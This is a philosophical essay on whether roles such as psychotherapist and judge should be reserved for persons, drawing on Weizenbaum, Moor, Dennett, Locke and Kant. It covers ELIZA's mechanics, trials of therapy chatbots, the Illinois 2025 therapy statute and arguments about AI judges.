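# Roles said to be reserved for persons, and the case for giving them to machines

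## What it means to reserve a role for persons

Many philosophers, churches and legislators hold that certain social roles belong to persons, and that a machine cannot fill them, or should not be given them, however well it performs. The usual examples are the therapist, the judge, the soldier, the carer and friend, the priest, the government minister and the inventor, along with the role of choosing what a society should aim at. Opponents reply that a role requires competence, which a machine might have without being a person. Both positions were in print by the end of the 1970s. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that it was obscene even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that nobody could tell a computer. The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, answered that how well a computer can judge is an empirical question.

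### Persons, tasks and roles

In this debate, a person is a being that can act for reasons, answer for what it does and make claims on others, while a human being is a member of a biological species. The two words cover almost the same individuals at present, so people often use them interchangeably, but a being could be one without being the other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), observed that we can easily imagine persons with a quite different biology on other planets, and that we already withhold full personhood, or large parts of it, from infants and from people whom psychiatrists have declared insane. The biological category is also imprecise. *Will We Really Know Them When We See Them?*, an article in the journal *Zygon*, notes that human genomes differ from one another and that most of what they have in common is also found in other animals.

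An automaton is a machine that does a task without being a person. The word covers ticket machines, and also present AI systems unless someone shows that they are persons. Moor likewise assumed that his computers were not persons, partly to keep civil rights out of the discussion and partly because no single machine he had in mind could do enough different things to be a candidate for personhood.

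A task is a piece of work with a result, such as adding up a column of figures. A role is a social position with its own tasks, powers and duties. A football referee has the task of spotting fouls, the power to award a penalty and the duty to favour neither side. If cameras took over all the spotting, the referee would still hold the role.

Functional competence is the ability to produce the results and justifications that a role requires, to a given standard. Moor explains how one might check for it. Where the standard is clear, as in betting on horses, a long record of winners is enough, and nobody needs the bettor's reasons. Where it is fuzzy, as in grading essays, there is no clean record of right and wrong answers, so one has to examine the justifications. His example of a machine whose justifications could pass some of this scrutiny is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians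 on drugs for bacterial infections. It used more than 200 rules and could cite them when a physician asked why. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor thinks that inspecting a program's inner workings may help but is unnecessary if it performs well enough, since we rarely look inside each other's heads before trusting each other's judgment.

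Roles often also involve answerability and standing. Answerability means that others can demand a justification for a decision and can blame or sanction whoever made it. Standing is the recognised authority an act needs in order to take effect. For example, a spectator who knows the rules of football better than the referee still cannot send a player off.

### What makes a person, on three accounts

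John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, distinguished "man" from "person" in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. He retells a story about an old parrot in Brazil that supposedly answered a prince's questions sensibly, and remarks that people who believed it would call the bird a rational parrot but not a man, because "man" includes a certain shape of body. A person, for Locke, is a thinking being with reason and reflection that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. Its past actions belong to it as far back as its consciousness reaches. If a prince's soul, carrying his consciousness, moved into a cobbler's body, the result would be the same person as the prince and accountable only for the prince's deeds, though nobody would say it was the same man (quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia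 of Philosophy's *Personal identity*). Anyone who takes this view has good reason to reserve for persons the roles that require someone to have a past of their own, such as debtor, penitent, or eyewitness in court, but this reason does not cover interpreters, whose work is done once the sentence is translated.

Immanuel Kant's *Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* defines a person as a being that is free, subject to moral law, and that others can regard as the author of its actions. Anything that cannot be such an author is a thing. Legal right and duty hold only between beings that have both rights and duties. Kant also held that the self-governing reason in each person gives each an equal worth and a claim to equal respect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains. A Kantian would therefore reserve for persons the roles of contracting party, voter,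 and official whose orders others must obey. He would object less to a machine that keeps an old man company, because warmth of feeling is not part of the definition, provided that nobody uses the machine as an excuse to treat the old man as a thing.

Dennett's account comes in layers. He takes six familiar conditions and argues that each is necessary for being a person in the moral sense:

1. The being is rational.
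2. We can ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to it.
3. We take a certain attitude towards it, treating it as something that has reasons.
4. It can return that attitude, which requires beliefs and desires about the beliefs and desires of others.
5. It can communicate in words.
6. It is conscious of itself in a special way, so that it can question its own motives and try to change them.

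Anything that meets one of the first three conditions meets all three, and each later condition depends on the ones before it. Many things that are plainly not persons meet the early conditions. A player who wants to beat a good chess computer does best to ask what it "wants" and "believes", and Dennett grants a potted ivy a very low place on the same scale. Responsibility comes only near the top. A being is responsible for an action only if it was aware of the action under the relevant description. Otherwise it cannot say why it acted, and a being that cannot give and take reasons cannot be argued out of anything. By this standard, machines can already fill the role of chess opponent, but the roles of negotiator and judge are harder to hand over. Dennett adds that the concept of a person is an ideal that real beings only approximate, so any pass mark would be arbitrary. If so, people decide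 where to draw the line between persons and machines, and they could reasonably move it.

The claim that "only a person can do that" is incomplete until the speaker names the property that matters, such as memory, accountability, empathy, or the capacity to mean what one says. That property is the criterion for reserving the role for persons, and different criteria reserve different roles.

### Cannot, ought not, may not

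People who want to keep a role for persons may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of support.

The constitutive claim is that a machine cannot fill the role, because nothing it did would count as filling it. Installing a dispenser that drops a medal into a retiring colleague's hand does not honour him unless some person means it as an honour. Anyone defending such a claim has to say what honouring consists of, and figures on how well the machine performs will not help.

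People who make the moral claim accept that a machine could fill the role but think we ought not to give it to one. For example, a school could let software decide which pupils to expel. A parent might object because it is unfair, or because of what the school owes a child, and would have to weigh that objection against whatever the software would do better.

A legal reservation is a rule that admits only natural persons, the lawyers' term for human beings as distinct from companies and other bodies with legal rights. You can find out whether a reservation exists by reading the statute. A reservation is good evidence of what the legislature wanted but not of what machines can do, and the legislature can repeal it.

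The first claim and the third are easy to confuse when a role depends on standing. A machine's verdict has no effect in a country whose law gives machines no authority to convict. This does not show that machines are by nature unable to convict, since a passer-by with no appointment cannot convict anyone either. If lack of standing is the only obstacle, parliament can remove it by changing the law, and an opponent who thinks that something would still be wrong needs a different criterion.

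### The standard argument

Most arguments for reserving a role fit one pattern:

1. Role R requires property P.
2. Only persons have P.
3. This machine is not a person.
4. So this machine cannot fill R, or ought not to.

"Requires" means different things in the two versions of the conclusion. In the constitutive version, it means that nothing without P counts as filling R. In the moral version, it means that whoever fills R ought to have P, which is a weaker claim and allows exceptions.

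A critic can attack the first premise by denying that R needs P. Weizenbaum held that a computer is an outsider to human affairs and so must decide on alien grounds. Moor answers that an informed outsider may decide very well, and that a computer that never catches a bacterial infection may still be very competent at making decisions about infections. On this reply, the role of adviser does not require having been ill, even though doctors and patients share that experience.

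The second premise fails if something that is not a person has P. Dennett's layers show how this could happen. If P is rationality in the thin sense in which a chess computer is rational, then non-persons already have it. The premise is safer if P is a higher layer, such as self-criticism or responsibility, but then it is harder to show that the role requires P. A ticket inspector, for example, hardly has to reflect on her own motives. Much of the argument over particular roles concerns this trade-off.

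The third premise fails if the machine is a person. It is the premise most vulnerable to future change, and it also depends on one's theory of personhood. If personhood develops from a history of relationships, as some of the theorists in *Will We Really Know Them When We See Them?* hold, nothing in principle limits it to human beings.

Someone may also accept all three premises and still resist the moral conclusion by arguing that other considerations outweigh the lack of P. Moor, for example, imagines computer-driven cars that cause far fewer deaths than human drivers, with accidents rising sharply whenever a passenger overrides the machine. He concludes that there would be a persuasive moral case for removing the override. He would even accept a somewhat less competent machine on a long space voyage, to spare human beings the tedium and danger. This reply has no force against the constitutive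 claim. If a dispenser cannot honour anyone, making it cheaper and more punctual does not change that. Its owner can argue at most that we should stop wanting the honour and accept the medal alone.

### Equal performance

An objection to giving a machine a role is contingent if it would no longer apply if the machine did the task as well as the best human being. Examples are "it makes too many mistakes" and "it cannot explain its decisions". An objection of principle would still apply, for instance that nobody would be there to take the blame. Moor applies this test when he asks what we should forbid computers to do even if they become competent, and the only thing he forbids outright is deciding our basic goals and values.

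If sincere regret counts as part of a good apology, then supposing that a machine apologises as well as the best human being assumes that the machine can sincerely regret. That is the property in dispute, so the supposition dismisses the objection by stipulation. Performance should therefore cover only what an observer could check, the results and the justifications, and leave open whether anything such as regret lies behind them.

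A contingent objection can still be strong, and may be decisive for decades. Moor warns that "the computer says so" carries no weight until someone has rigorously tested the computer's competence. He describes a company spokesman who announces that a computer has chosen a layoff of 20% when it only identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. An objection of principle may be wrong even if it would still apply to a machine that performed as well as a person.

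### Ability and power

If a machine performs as well as a person, it has the ability to fill the person's role, but ability alone does not give anyone a role. Moor distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the power to make them, which involves being in the appropriate situation and having the authority. Many people have the ability to make the decisions of a president of the United States, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution.

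Moor needs the distinction to answer the objection that computers never decide anything because people merely use them to decide. He replies that citizens also use a president to make decisions, and the president is still a decision maker. To show that computers have the ability to decide, he points to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, adjusted its scoring over many games and eventually beat a human champion. Moor holds that surveying options, evaluating them and choosing one is making a decision in the full sense, whereas tossing a coin only selects an option.

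Competence does not confer power, then, so evidence of competence cannot settle on its own whom to appoint. Having power does not make a machine responsible either. In Moor's view, a computer may cause an outcome but bears no legal or moral responsibility for it ("One cannot sue a computer"), so the people who delegated the decision must keep asking whether the machine is competent and why they should use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* sets out four senses of responsibility distinguished by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: having the duties of a role, causing something, being liable for harm, and having the capacity to understand and follow norms. A machine can plainly cause something, but writers disagree about whether it has the capacity to understand and follow norms.

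### A printed promise

A woman buys a ticket from a station machine that has run out of change. The machine keeps her twenty-pound note and prints a slip that reads "I promise to repay you." Who owes her the money?

The role here is promiser, and the most likely criterion is the capacity to mean the words and to answer for them later. Dennett borrows the philosopher Paul Grice's analysis of meaning, on which a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends her audience to respond in a certain way, to recognise that intention, and to respond because they recognise it. A kiosk that prints a slip whenever its coin tray is empty has no such intentions. Dennett thought that exchanges with computers in Fortran, a programming language, fell short for a similar reason, because the programmer gets her result without the machine having to recognise what she intends. He did not claim that future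 computers would also fall short, so a kiosk with a conversational AI system inside would have to be examined afresh.

Locke's criterion raises a different doubt, since tomorrow the kiosk may have a record of the slip without being conscious of having promised. Kant's raises another, because no one can compel a kiosk, and he counts keeping a contractual promise as a duty of right, which others may enforce by compulsion.

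On the constitutive claim, then, the kiosk has promised nothing. The woman is still owed something, though, because a court would probably treat the slip as a promise by the company that installed the machine. Someone might add the moral claim that the company should not print "I" on its slips, because the word misleads customers about whom to pursue.

Suppose the kiosk repays every customer within the hour, more reliably than the most honest human borrower. The worry about losing twenty pounds no longer applies. But if the money fails to arrive one day, the kiosk has malfunctioned, and it still sounds odd to say that it broke its word. How much this matters depends on what the woman wanted. If she only wanted her money back, the first premise fails, because paying out is a task that can be done without making a promise.

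A clerk at the ticket window could have written the same slip, and her power to commit the company's money would have come from the company, as the kiosk's does. But she could also have promised to see to it herself, and the woman could then have held her, as well as the company, to a promise.

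## The psychotherapist

Psychotherapists treat mental distress mainly by talking with the patient, so the first computer program that could hold a conversation soon raised the question of whether a machine could do their job. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. Ten years later, in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that nobody should let a machine do a psychotherapist's job.

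### How ELIZA worked

Weizenbaum called the program ELIZA, after the flower girl in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady. In *ELIZA* (1966), he compares it to a foreigner with a good ear and little English who wants to seem interested. On hearing "I am very unhappy these days", the foreigner recognises only the words "I am", and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days without needing to know what "unhappy" means.

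ELIZA did much the same with typed text. Suppose a patient types "It seems that you hate me":

1. The program looks up each word, from left to right, in a dictionary of keywords, and finds "you".
2. It tries the patterns stored with that keyword. One of them is: any number of words, then "you", then any number of words, then "me". The sentence fits, so the program splits it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
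3. A rule attached to the pattern discards the first part and puts the third between the stock phrase "What makes you think I" and the word "you".
4. The program prints "What makes you think I hate you".

If the patient had left off the word "me", the pattern would have failed and the program would have tried others. The last one on the list required only that "you" occur somewhere, so it always matched. Weizenbaum also ranked the keywords. He put "everybody" above "I", as Berry explains in *The Limits of Computation* (2023), because people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, and the program could then ask who it was. When a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed an empty remark or went back to something the patient had typed earlier. In the best-known sample conversation, a woman who has been talking about her father types "Bullies", and the program asks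 whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. A program can produce this reply, which reads like a therapist's insight, without any idea of what a bully is.

Weizenbaum kept the keywords and rules apart from the program, in what he called a script, and by 1966 he had scripts in Welsh and German as well as English. DOCTOR, the script that made ELIZA famous, imitated a therapist in the school of Carl Rogers, an American psychologist who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because it is one of the few conversations in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", she assumes he has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. The patient supplies the knowledge and insight she credits to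 the other party, and this maintains her sense of being heard and understood. Weizenbaum added that this sense may be an illusion in real life too.

### Psychiatrists take an interest

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA and knew what it was, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) traces this story to a 1967 article. The project also found that someone had tidied up the famous sample conversation before publication. In a version from March 1965, the patient hopes to get along with her father, but in the published version it is her mother. The sample therefore shows what the program's rules can produce, but it is poor evidence of how any real session went. The secretary's request is better evidence, but it shows only that people can become involved with such a program, not that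 the program did her any good.

In 1966 three psychiatrists wrote in *The Journal of Nervous and Mental Disease* that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour, according to a *New Yorker* article that EMHIC Global reproduces. Under their proposal, human therapists would remain and help to design and run the system. The idea had some merit for patients who had no hope of seeing a therapist, but it appalled Weizenbaum. In a passage that Asia Times quotes, he lists three shocks that followed ELIZA's success: practising psychiatrists' serious belief that the program could grow into a nearly automatic form of psychotherapy, how quickly users became attached to it, and a widespread belief that it had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language.

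Weizenbaum had thought that a therapist must come to understand a patient's problems by recognising them himself. In an excerpt at Datamuseum.dk, he expresses dismay that even one psychiatrist would replace this crucial part of therapy with "pure technique". ELIZA was only technique, and he had explained in print how little it contained. His 1976 book grew out of this reaction, but it also covers the courts, the military and the standing of science.

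### Correct decisions on the wrong bases

Weizenbaum did not argue that computers are too stupid to be psychiatrists. He set out his position again in April 1976 in a reply to a hostile reviewer, *A Response to John McCarthy*, and together with the book it yields the following argument:

1. Nobody can put an upper limit on the intelligence that a computer could in principle attain.
2. A computer gets its knowledge from its own experience of the world, which must differ from a human being's.
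3. Its intelligence is therefore always alien to human intelligence with respect to a certain range of human affairs.
4. Psychiatric and judicial decisions fall within that range.
5. A computer may sometimes reach the correct decision in such matters, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".
6. So we ought not to give computers such tasks.

He justifies the second step by arguing that an organism's problems arise from its own biological and emotional needs. In a passage that the bookseller Bookpine quotes, he concludes that no computer can confront genuine human problems in human terms. On this view, more facts about grief would not help the machine, because it has no loved ones whose loss it could grieve.

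The argument depends mostly on the fifth step. A program might recommend a man for urgent admission to hospital because his sentences have the same average length as those of earlier patients who harmed themselves. A psychiatrist might recommend the same thing because she has understood that he no longer expects to see his children. Suppose both recommendations are correct, and the program may have the better record. Weizenbaum would still reject the program's recommendation, because its basis is not something that the man or anyone who cares about him could recognise as a reason. This is a moral claim, since he writes that computers *can* make psychiatric judgments and objects to our letting them.

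The book also contains a second argument. The page, which Berry (2024) quotes at length in *Judging Computation*, ends with the remark that since we do not now have any way of making computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The repeated "now" makes this objection contingent on the present lack of wise computers, whereas "always and necessarily" makes the first objection one of principle. Weizenbaum does not seem to have noticed that he was offering two arguments, or perhaps he thought that the first guaranteed the second. A reader who rejects the first can still accept the second, which is enough to oppose giving the psychotherapist's role to a program such as ELIZA.

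His distinction between deciding and choosing lies behind both. Deciding, as Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises it, is a computational activity that someone can ultimately program. Choosing is a product of judgment, which can take in non-numerical factors such as emotions. Weizenbaum thought "judgment" was the wrong word for what a computer does, because logic alone determines its result. Consider a woman who asks in therapy whether she should leave her husband. A program could list the likely consequences of leaving and staying, weight them by what she has said she values, and decide the question by picking the option with the higher total. But she may have come because she does not know what she values, and no total will settle that for her. She has to choose, and the therapist's job is to help her do it.

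The example shows why the distinction appealed to him, and also where it is weak. The checkers program that Moor describes, which revises its own scoring as it learns, already does more than Weizenbaum's "deciding" suggests. Having only one possible outcome does not separate deciding from choosing either. Chatbots now usually draw their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, but nobody would say that this randomness lets them choose. The remaining difference seems to be that a chooser settles what is to matter to her, which no one can do for her. If so, the distinction is a better reason to reserve the patient's role for persons than the therapist's, because a human therapist who told the woman what to want would be doing his job badly.

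*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) reconstructs the argument beneath the book's rhetoric as a short syllogism: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore any part of our experience that language cannot describe; so it is wrong to give them tasks that need understanding and empathy. Buchanan, who had worked on the medical program MYCIN, objects that the first premise is harder to apply than it looks. We want voting to treat people as anonymous, for example. Something similar is true of parts of mental health care, since callers to a crisis line often value their anonymity. Buchanan adds that, taken to its extreme, the argument implies that the worst human decision maker is better qualified than the best possible program. He recommends building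 programs that can show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, and giving them to people who are willing to overrule them.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg was also unimpressed by most of the book, but he found one point in it persuasive. In *Weizenbaum book*, a message to McCarthy that contains his review, Lederberg (1976) writes that the compassion and judgment with which people understand one another require the lifelong experience of having been human, "of having shared love". He thought it both unlikely and undesirable that anyone would offer machines this experience. He added that we must make equally sure that the people we trust for ethical leadership deserve it on the same grounds. Applied to therapy, this requirement raises a difficulty for Weizenbaum's position. If shared human experience is the criterion, a therapist who has it but does not use it is hardly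 better suited to the role than a machine, and a licence does not guarantee that he will use it.

### McCarthy and the word "cure"

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had named artificial intelligence, wrote the most combative review. He read Weizenbaum's book as claiming, among other things, that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people and that there are tasks we should not program them to do. Weizenbaum denied making the first claim but stood by the second. McCarthy had answered the second by agreeing that computers should not do a task that should not be done at all, but arguing that psychotherapy is plainly worth doing in some circumstances. He saw no objection to using a machine if it could cure people.

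Weizenbaum replied by comparing machine therapy to prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that severs connections in the front of the brain. Lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, he argued, but the question is what harm it does to the patient. He wrote that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance from the body he is cutting but should remember at some level that it belongs to a whole person, and that nobody should ever encourage the patient to regard himself as a mere object. His objection was basically that he feared therapy by computer "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image". He also believed that the resulting picture of what it is to be human would do ruinous harm to human culture.

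McCarthy replied within two days, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), that he would rather say lobotomy does not cure people at all, since it destroys essential parts of their personalities. This changes the argument. If "cure" already includes the patient's view of himself, then a machine that left its patients feeling like faulty appliances would not have cured them, and it would fail McCarthy's own test. The two men would then disagree only over whether machine therapy has this effect. Weizenbaum said that it necessarily does, but he offered no study or mechanism, and his own secretary seems to have felt more like someone with a confidant than like an object under repair. Researchers could test this by asking patients, before and after treatment, how they regard themselves. The wider claim about human culture is much harder to test, because a whole society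 might slowly come to think of people as machines even if no single patient got worse.

McCarthy also attacked the idea that different experience makes an intelligence alien. He pointed out that people who are deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. The example shows that a mind can learn about the world in an unusual way without becoming alien. But a deaf and blind child gets hungry, wants company and fears being left alone, and Weizenbaum based his argument on needs of this kind. McCarthy would have needed an example of a being that understood human distress without sharing any of the needs behind it.

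McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed less about the practical question than their tone suggests. McCarthy had no computer therapist he was willing to support, and thought work on one was premature until people better understood mental processes. He objected to Weizenbaum calling the whole enterprise "obscene" because he thought the word would encourage people who wanted to stop such research. He also asked whether it would be immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, with medicine's customary precautions for testing efficacy and side effects.

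### What survives Moor's reply

Moor's 1979 reply to Weizenbaum was calmer and more effective. He argues that an informed outsider may decide well, as when a foreign physician makes better medical decisions than anyone in the community she is visiting. He also points out that Weizenbaum never explains whether "bases" means the computer's internal operation or the justifications it could give for its decisions.

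If Weizenbaum means internal operation by "bases", the demand for human bases is hard to state. Moor observes that whether a computer works on the same basis as a person depends on how we describe it. The checkers program looks ahead as a human player does, but it scores positions with a polynomial. A machine that surpassed human experts would also very likely work differently from them, so requiring it to work as they do may mean requiring it to repeat their mistakes. If "bases" means justifications, nothing shows that the computer's must always be unacceptable. Psychiatry, like the grading of essays, has fuzzy standards, and Moor can conceive of a computer that supported its judgments with instructive clinical observations or even an improved theory of mental illness. He concedes that this may never happen, but Weizenbaum needed to show that it could not happen.

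Weizenbaum's argument therefore fails to show that machines must be incompetent in psychiatry. The case of the man with the short sentences shows how one would now handle Weizenbaum's complaint. Experts will mark down the program's justification if the program can only report that the sentences are short, but they may accept it if the program can explain what the change in the man's speech indicates and what else it might indicate, however strange its circuits are.

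Moor's reply doesn't address everything Weizenbaum cared about. Moor writes about psychiatric judgments, such as a diagnosis or a recommended treatment, which a panel of experts can assess from the file. Psychotherapy consists of many hours of conversation. Experts can assess transcripts too, and supervisors of trainee therapists do something similar, so Moor's method applies more widely than Weizenbaum would have liked. But a transcript cannot show whether anyone understood the patient. If being understood by someone is part of the treatment, rather than a means to good remarks, then a patient who hears perfect remarks but is understood by no one has missed part of her treatment.

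Weizenbaum's worry about answerability also still stands. Berry reports that in 1972 he complained that no human being was any longer responsible for "what the machine says", and that this left people with no basis for challenging it. A clinic can meet much of this worry by putting a named person in charge who must explain and answer for the treatment. That would not satisfy Weizenbaum, but it makes his worry a better argument for conditions on the use of machines than for a ban. Moor was discussing competence at decisions, so his argument doesn't address Weizenbaum's prediction about patients' self-image either, but that prediction still has to be tested.

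### Does a therapist have to feel anything?

More recent critics have taken up the thought behind Weizenbaum's remark about "pure technique". The philosophers Carlos Montemayor and Abrol Fairweather and the psychiatrist Jodi Halpern argue in *In Principle Obstacles for Empathic AI* (2021) that empathy sets a limit which no technical progress will remove. A machine might work out what someone feels from a face or a sentence, but good clinicians, on their account, need to feel something in response. A doctor whose mood shifts when a patient casually mentions her late brother becomes curious and asks about him. Because a machine has no feelings, it can only simulate concern, and they think it is ethically wrong to offer a suffering person that simulation in place of the real thing.

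This argument follows the standard pattern. It holds that therapy requires felt empathy, that only beings with feelings have it, and that the machine has no feelings. Even if the last two premises are true, the first could still be false, because felt empathy serves several purposes in therapy and something else might serve some of them.

One function of empathy is to direct the therapist's attention. The doctor noticed the brother because the mention of him moved her. But a program could flag every dead relative who is mentioned once and never again, and it would not miss any through tiredness. Whether it would pick out the right relative is a question about performance. To that extent the objection is contingent, although the article's title presents it as one of principle.

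Empathy also comforts the patient by making her feel less alone. This comfort seems to depend on what she believes rather than on what the therapist feels. Weizenbaum half admitted this when he wrote that the sense of being understood may be an illusion between human beings too. A therapist with a toothache may feel nothing for the patient all session and hide it well. The patient still goes home comforted, and it would be odd to deny that she had been to therapy. With a machine, however, she may stop being comforted once she remembers what it is. Experiments in which people receive the same message labelled as coming from a human or an AI offer some evidence on this. If the comfort lasts only while she forgets, the clinic has an interest in her forgetting, and the complaint about deception becomes serious.

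A patient may still want to be understood by someone, and not merely to feel as if she were. If she later discovered that her therapist had felt only boredom for three years, she could reasonably feel cheated even if her depression had lifted, because she had wanted more than relief from her symptoms and believed that she was getting it. This seems to me the part of the empathy argument that no improvement in the machine can answer, but it covers only therapies in which the patient came partly for the relationship. It does not apply to someone who wants to stop panicking on trains and needs a patient instructor to take him through the exercises. Such exercises are part of cognitive behavioural therapy, which aims to change habits of thought and behaviour. The chatbot Woebot drew on this therapy, and Asia Times reported that it was holding over four million conversations a week, most of them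 presumably with people who wanted help with a bad day.

### Trials and harms

McCarthy's question about testing now has a partial answer. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College had trained on therapeutic dialogues written by experts. They randomly assigned roughly two hundred adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to either several weeks with Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms fell in both groups, but clearly more in the Therabot group. Participants also rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients tend to rate theirs with human therapists. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when something went wrong, so the trial tested a supervised chatbot.

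Random assignment matters because people often seek help when they feel worst and would have improved somewhat anyway. Comparison with a waiting list accounts for that improvement, but it cannot show which part of the treatment worked. People with the chatbot also had daily attention, a reason to expect improvement and a routine of writing down their troubles, any of which might have helped. People on the list knew they were getting nothing yet, which may have discouraged them and made the difference look larger. Since no group saw a human therapist, the trial also cannot show that Therabot works as well as one. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to the chatbot or a competent therapist and follow both groups long enough to see who relapses. To find out what the conversation adds, they would need another group to do the same exercises from a workbook.

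Even so, the result counts against the strongest form of the empathy argument. If the improvement is real, some patients can get substantially better without anyone feeling anything for them during the sessions. They might still have improved more with a person who felt something for them.

The recorded harms are mostly failures of competence. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after users reported that it had given them dieting advice. Moore, Grabb, Agnew and colleagues found in *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (2025) that chatbots expressed more stigma towards some conditions, such as schizophrenia, than towards depression, and sometimes answered signs of suicidal thinking as if they were ordinary requests for information. A human therapist who did these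 things would be a bad one, and developers can try to correct these faults in a machine. The failures are strong reasons not to leave a vulnerable patient alone with such a system today, but they do not support the claim that a machine could never be good enough.

### The Illinois statute

In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting work such as preparing notes, as long as they remain responsible for the result. If the software works from a recording or transcript of a session, the client must consent in writing. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients or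 detect their emotions. The Act does not cover religious counselling, peer support or self-help material that is not presented as therapy.

The law's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. This reason depends on the provider's competence, so it applies equally to an untrained human and would lose its force against a machine that had proved competent. The exceptions fit this reading too. A legislature that thought suffering people must always have a listener with feelings would hardly have left them free to work through a self-help book alone. It also would not have required a licence if it had simply trusted human sympathy.

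The rules go further than the reason for them justifies. A therapist in Illinois may not let a machine conduct a therapeutic conversation, even under close supervision, and the Act gives developers no examination or trial by which a system could qualify. One can defend this as caution, since regulators have little experience of testing such systems and patients in a crisis are poor judges of quality. But even if a chatbot outperformed every therapist in the state, a company could not legally offer it there as therapy until the legislature changed the law.

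## The judge

Weizenbaum objected to computer judges for the same reason he objected to computer psychiatrists, and Moor's reply about the well-informed outsider applies to both. But a patient who dislikes her therapist can switch or stop going, while a defendant has to stay, and prison officers will carry out the judge's decision. Recent arguments for human judges therefore tend to start from what we owe people before we use force on them, and focus less on what a judge has to know.

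Judges also do several jobs. At a trial they may have to find out what happened, apply the law to it and set a sentence or remedy. On higher courts they also develop the law by settling points that earlier cases left open. An argument that only humans should sentence burglars may not apply to a dispute over an unpaid invoice.

### Role reversibility

Two American law professors, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base their case for human judges on equality between citizens. In outline, they argue:

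1. In a democracy, citizens should govern one another as equals.
2. They do so in court only if those who judge are open to being judged in turn, so that judge and defendant could in principle change places.
3. A machine cannot stand trial or serve a sentence.
4. So a machine ought not to judge people, however accurate it becomes.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who could be on trial herself next year has a reason to think "there but for the grace of God". They admit that juries did not originate for this purpose, but they count it among the best reasons for keeping them. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

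Many human judges, however, will never stand in the defendant's place. An American immigration judge who is a citizen can order a man's deportation but cannot be deported herself. In England only a mother can commit the crime of infanticide, but a man may preside over her trial. A judge of seventy is too old to be tried in a youth court.

One could relax the requirement so that a judge need only be subject to the courts in general. The immigration judge would then qualify, because the police could arrest her for theft. But knowing that she could be charged with theft does little to help her understand what it is like to be deported. Alternatively, one could say that she might have been born abroad and should bear this in mind. That is good advice, but it relies on her imagination and no longer requires her to run any risk. Also, people who run the same risks as a defendant don't always sympathise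 with him.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes a more general objection. He accepts that human judges should be open to judgment themselves, but holds that this formal ideal serves further ends, which a system with machine judges might achieve another way. For example, a human judge who was above the law might be tempted to go easy on his own class and hard on everyone else's. A machine belongs to no class, so it may not need the same restraint. The people who commission and configure it do, but the law can restrain them by making them liable to trial before the same machine.

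In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) replied that their reason for human judgment would hold even if machines produced better results by every measure. They now tied that reason to mercy, which they traced through Greek and Roman thought from Anaximander to Seneca. They argued that role reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and cannot be automated, even in principle.

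Whether a program can show mercy depends on what mercy is. If it is a lighter sentence than the rules would normally produce, a program can give one. If mercy requires someone with the power to punish to hold back out of pity, nothing a program does will count, and the moral claim about equality then depends on this claim about what mercy is. That claim is plausible, but a man facing ten years in prison would presumably accept five from anyone, and only some defendants would care whether the lighter sentence came from pity.

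### Answerability for the verdict

Another argument holds that someone must answer for the verdict:

1. A verdict can take away a person's liberty or property, so he may demand that whoever gave it justify it, and the public may blame or remove someone who judges badly.
2. Only a being that understands such a demand, and has something to lose from blame or removal, can answer in this sense.
3. A machine is not such a being.
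4. So a machine ought not to give verdicts.

Human courts meet this standard less well than one might expect. English and American jurors say only "guilty" or "not guilty", and no one can make them explain. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit sometimes disposes of an appeal with the single word "Affirmed". French judges who sit as a panel give a single collective judgment and keep their deliberations secret. An American judge is immune from damages claims over her judicial acts, and Congress does not remove federal judges for getting the law wrong. The legal system gives judges these protections because a judge who feared being sued might decide in favour of whoever could sue her.

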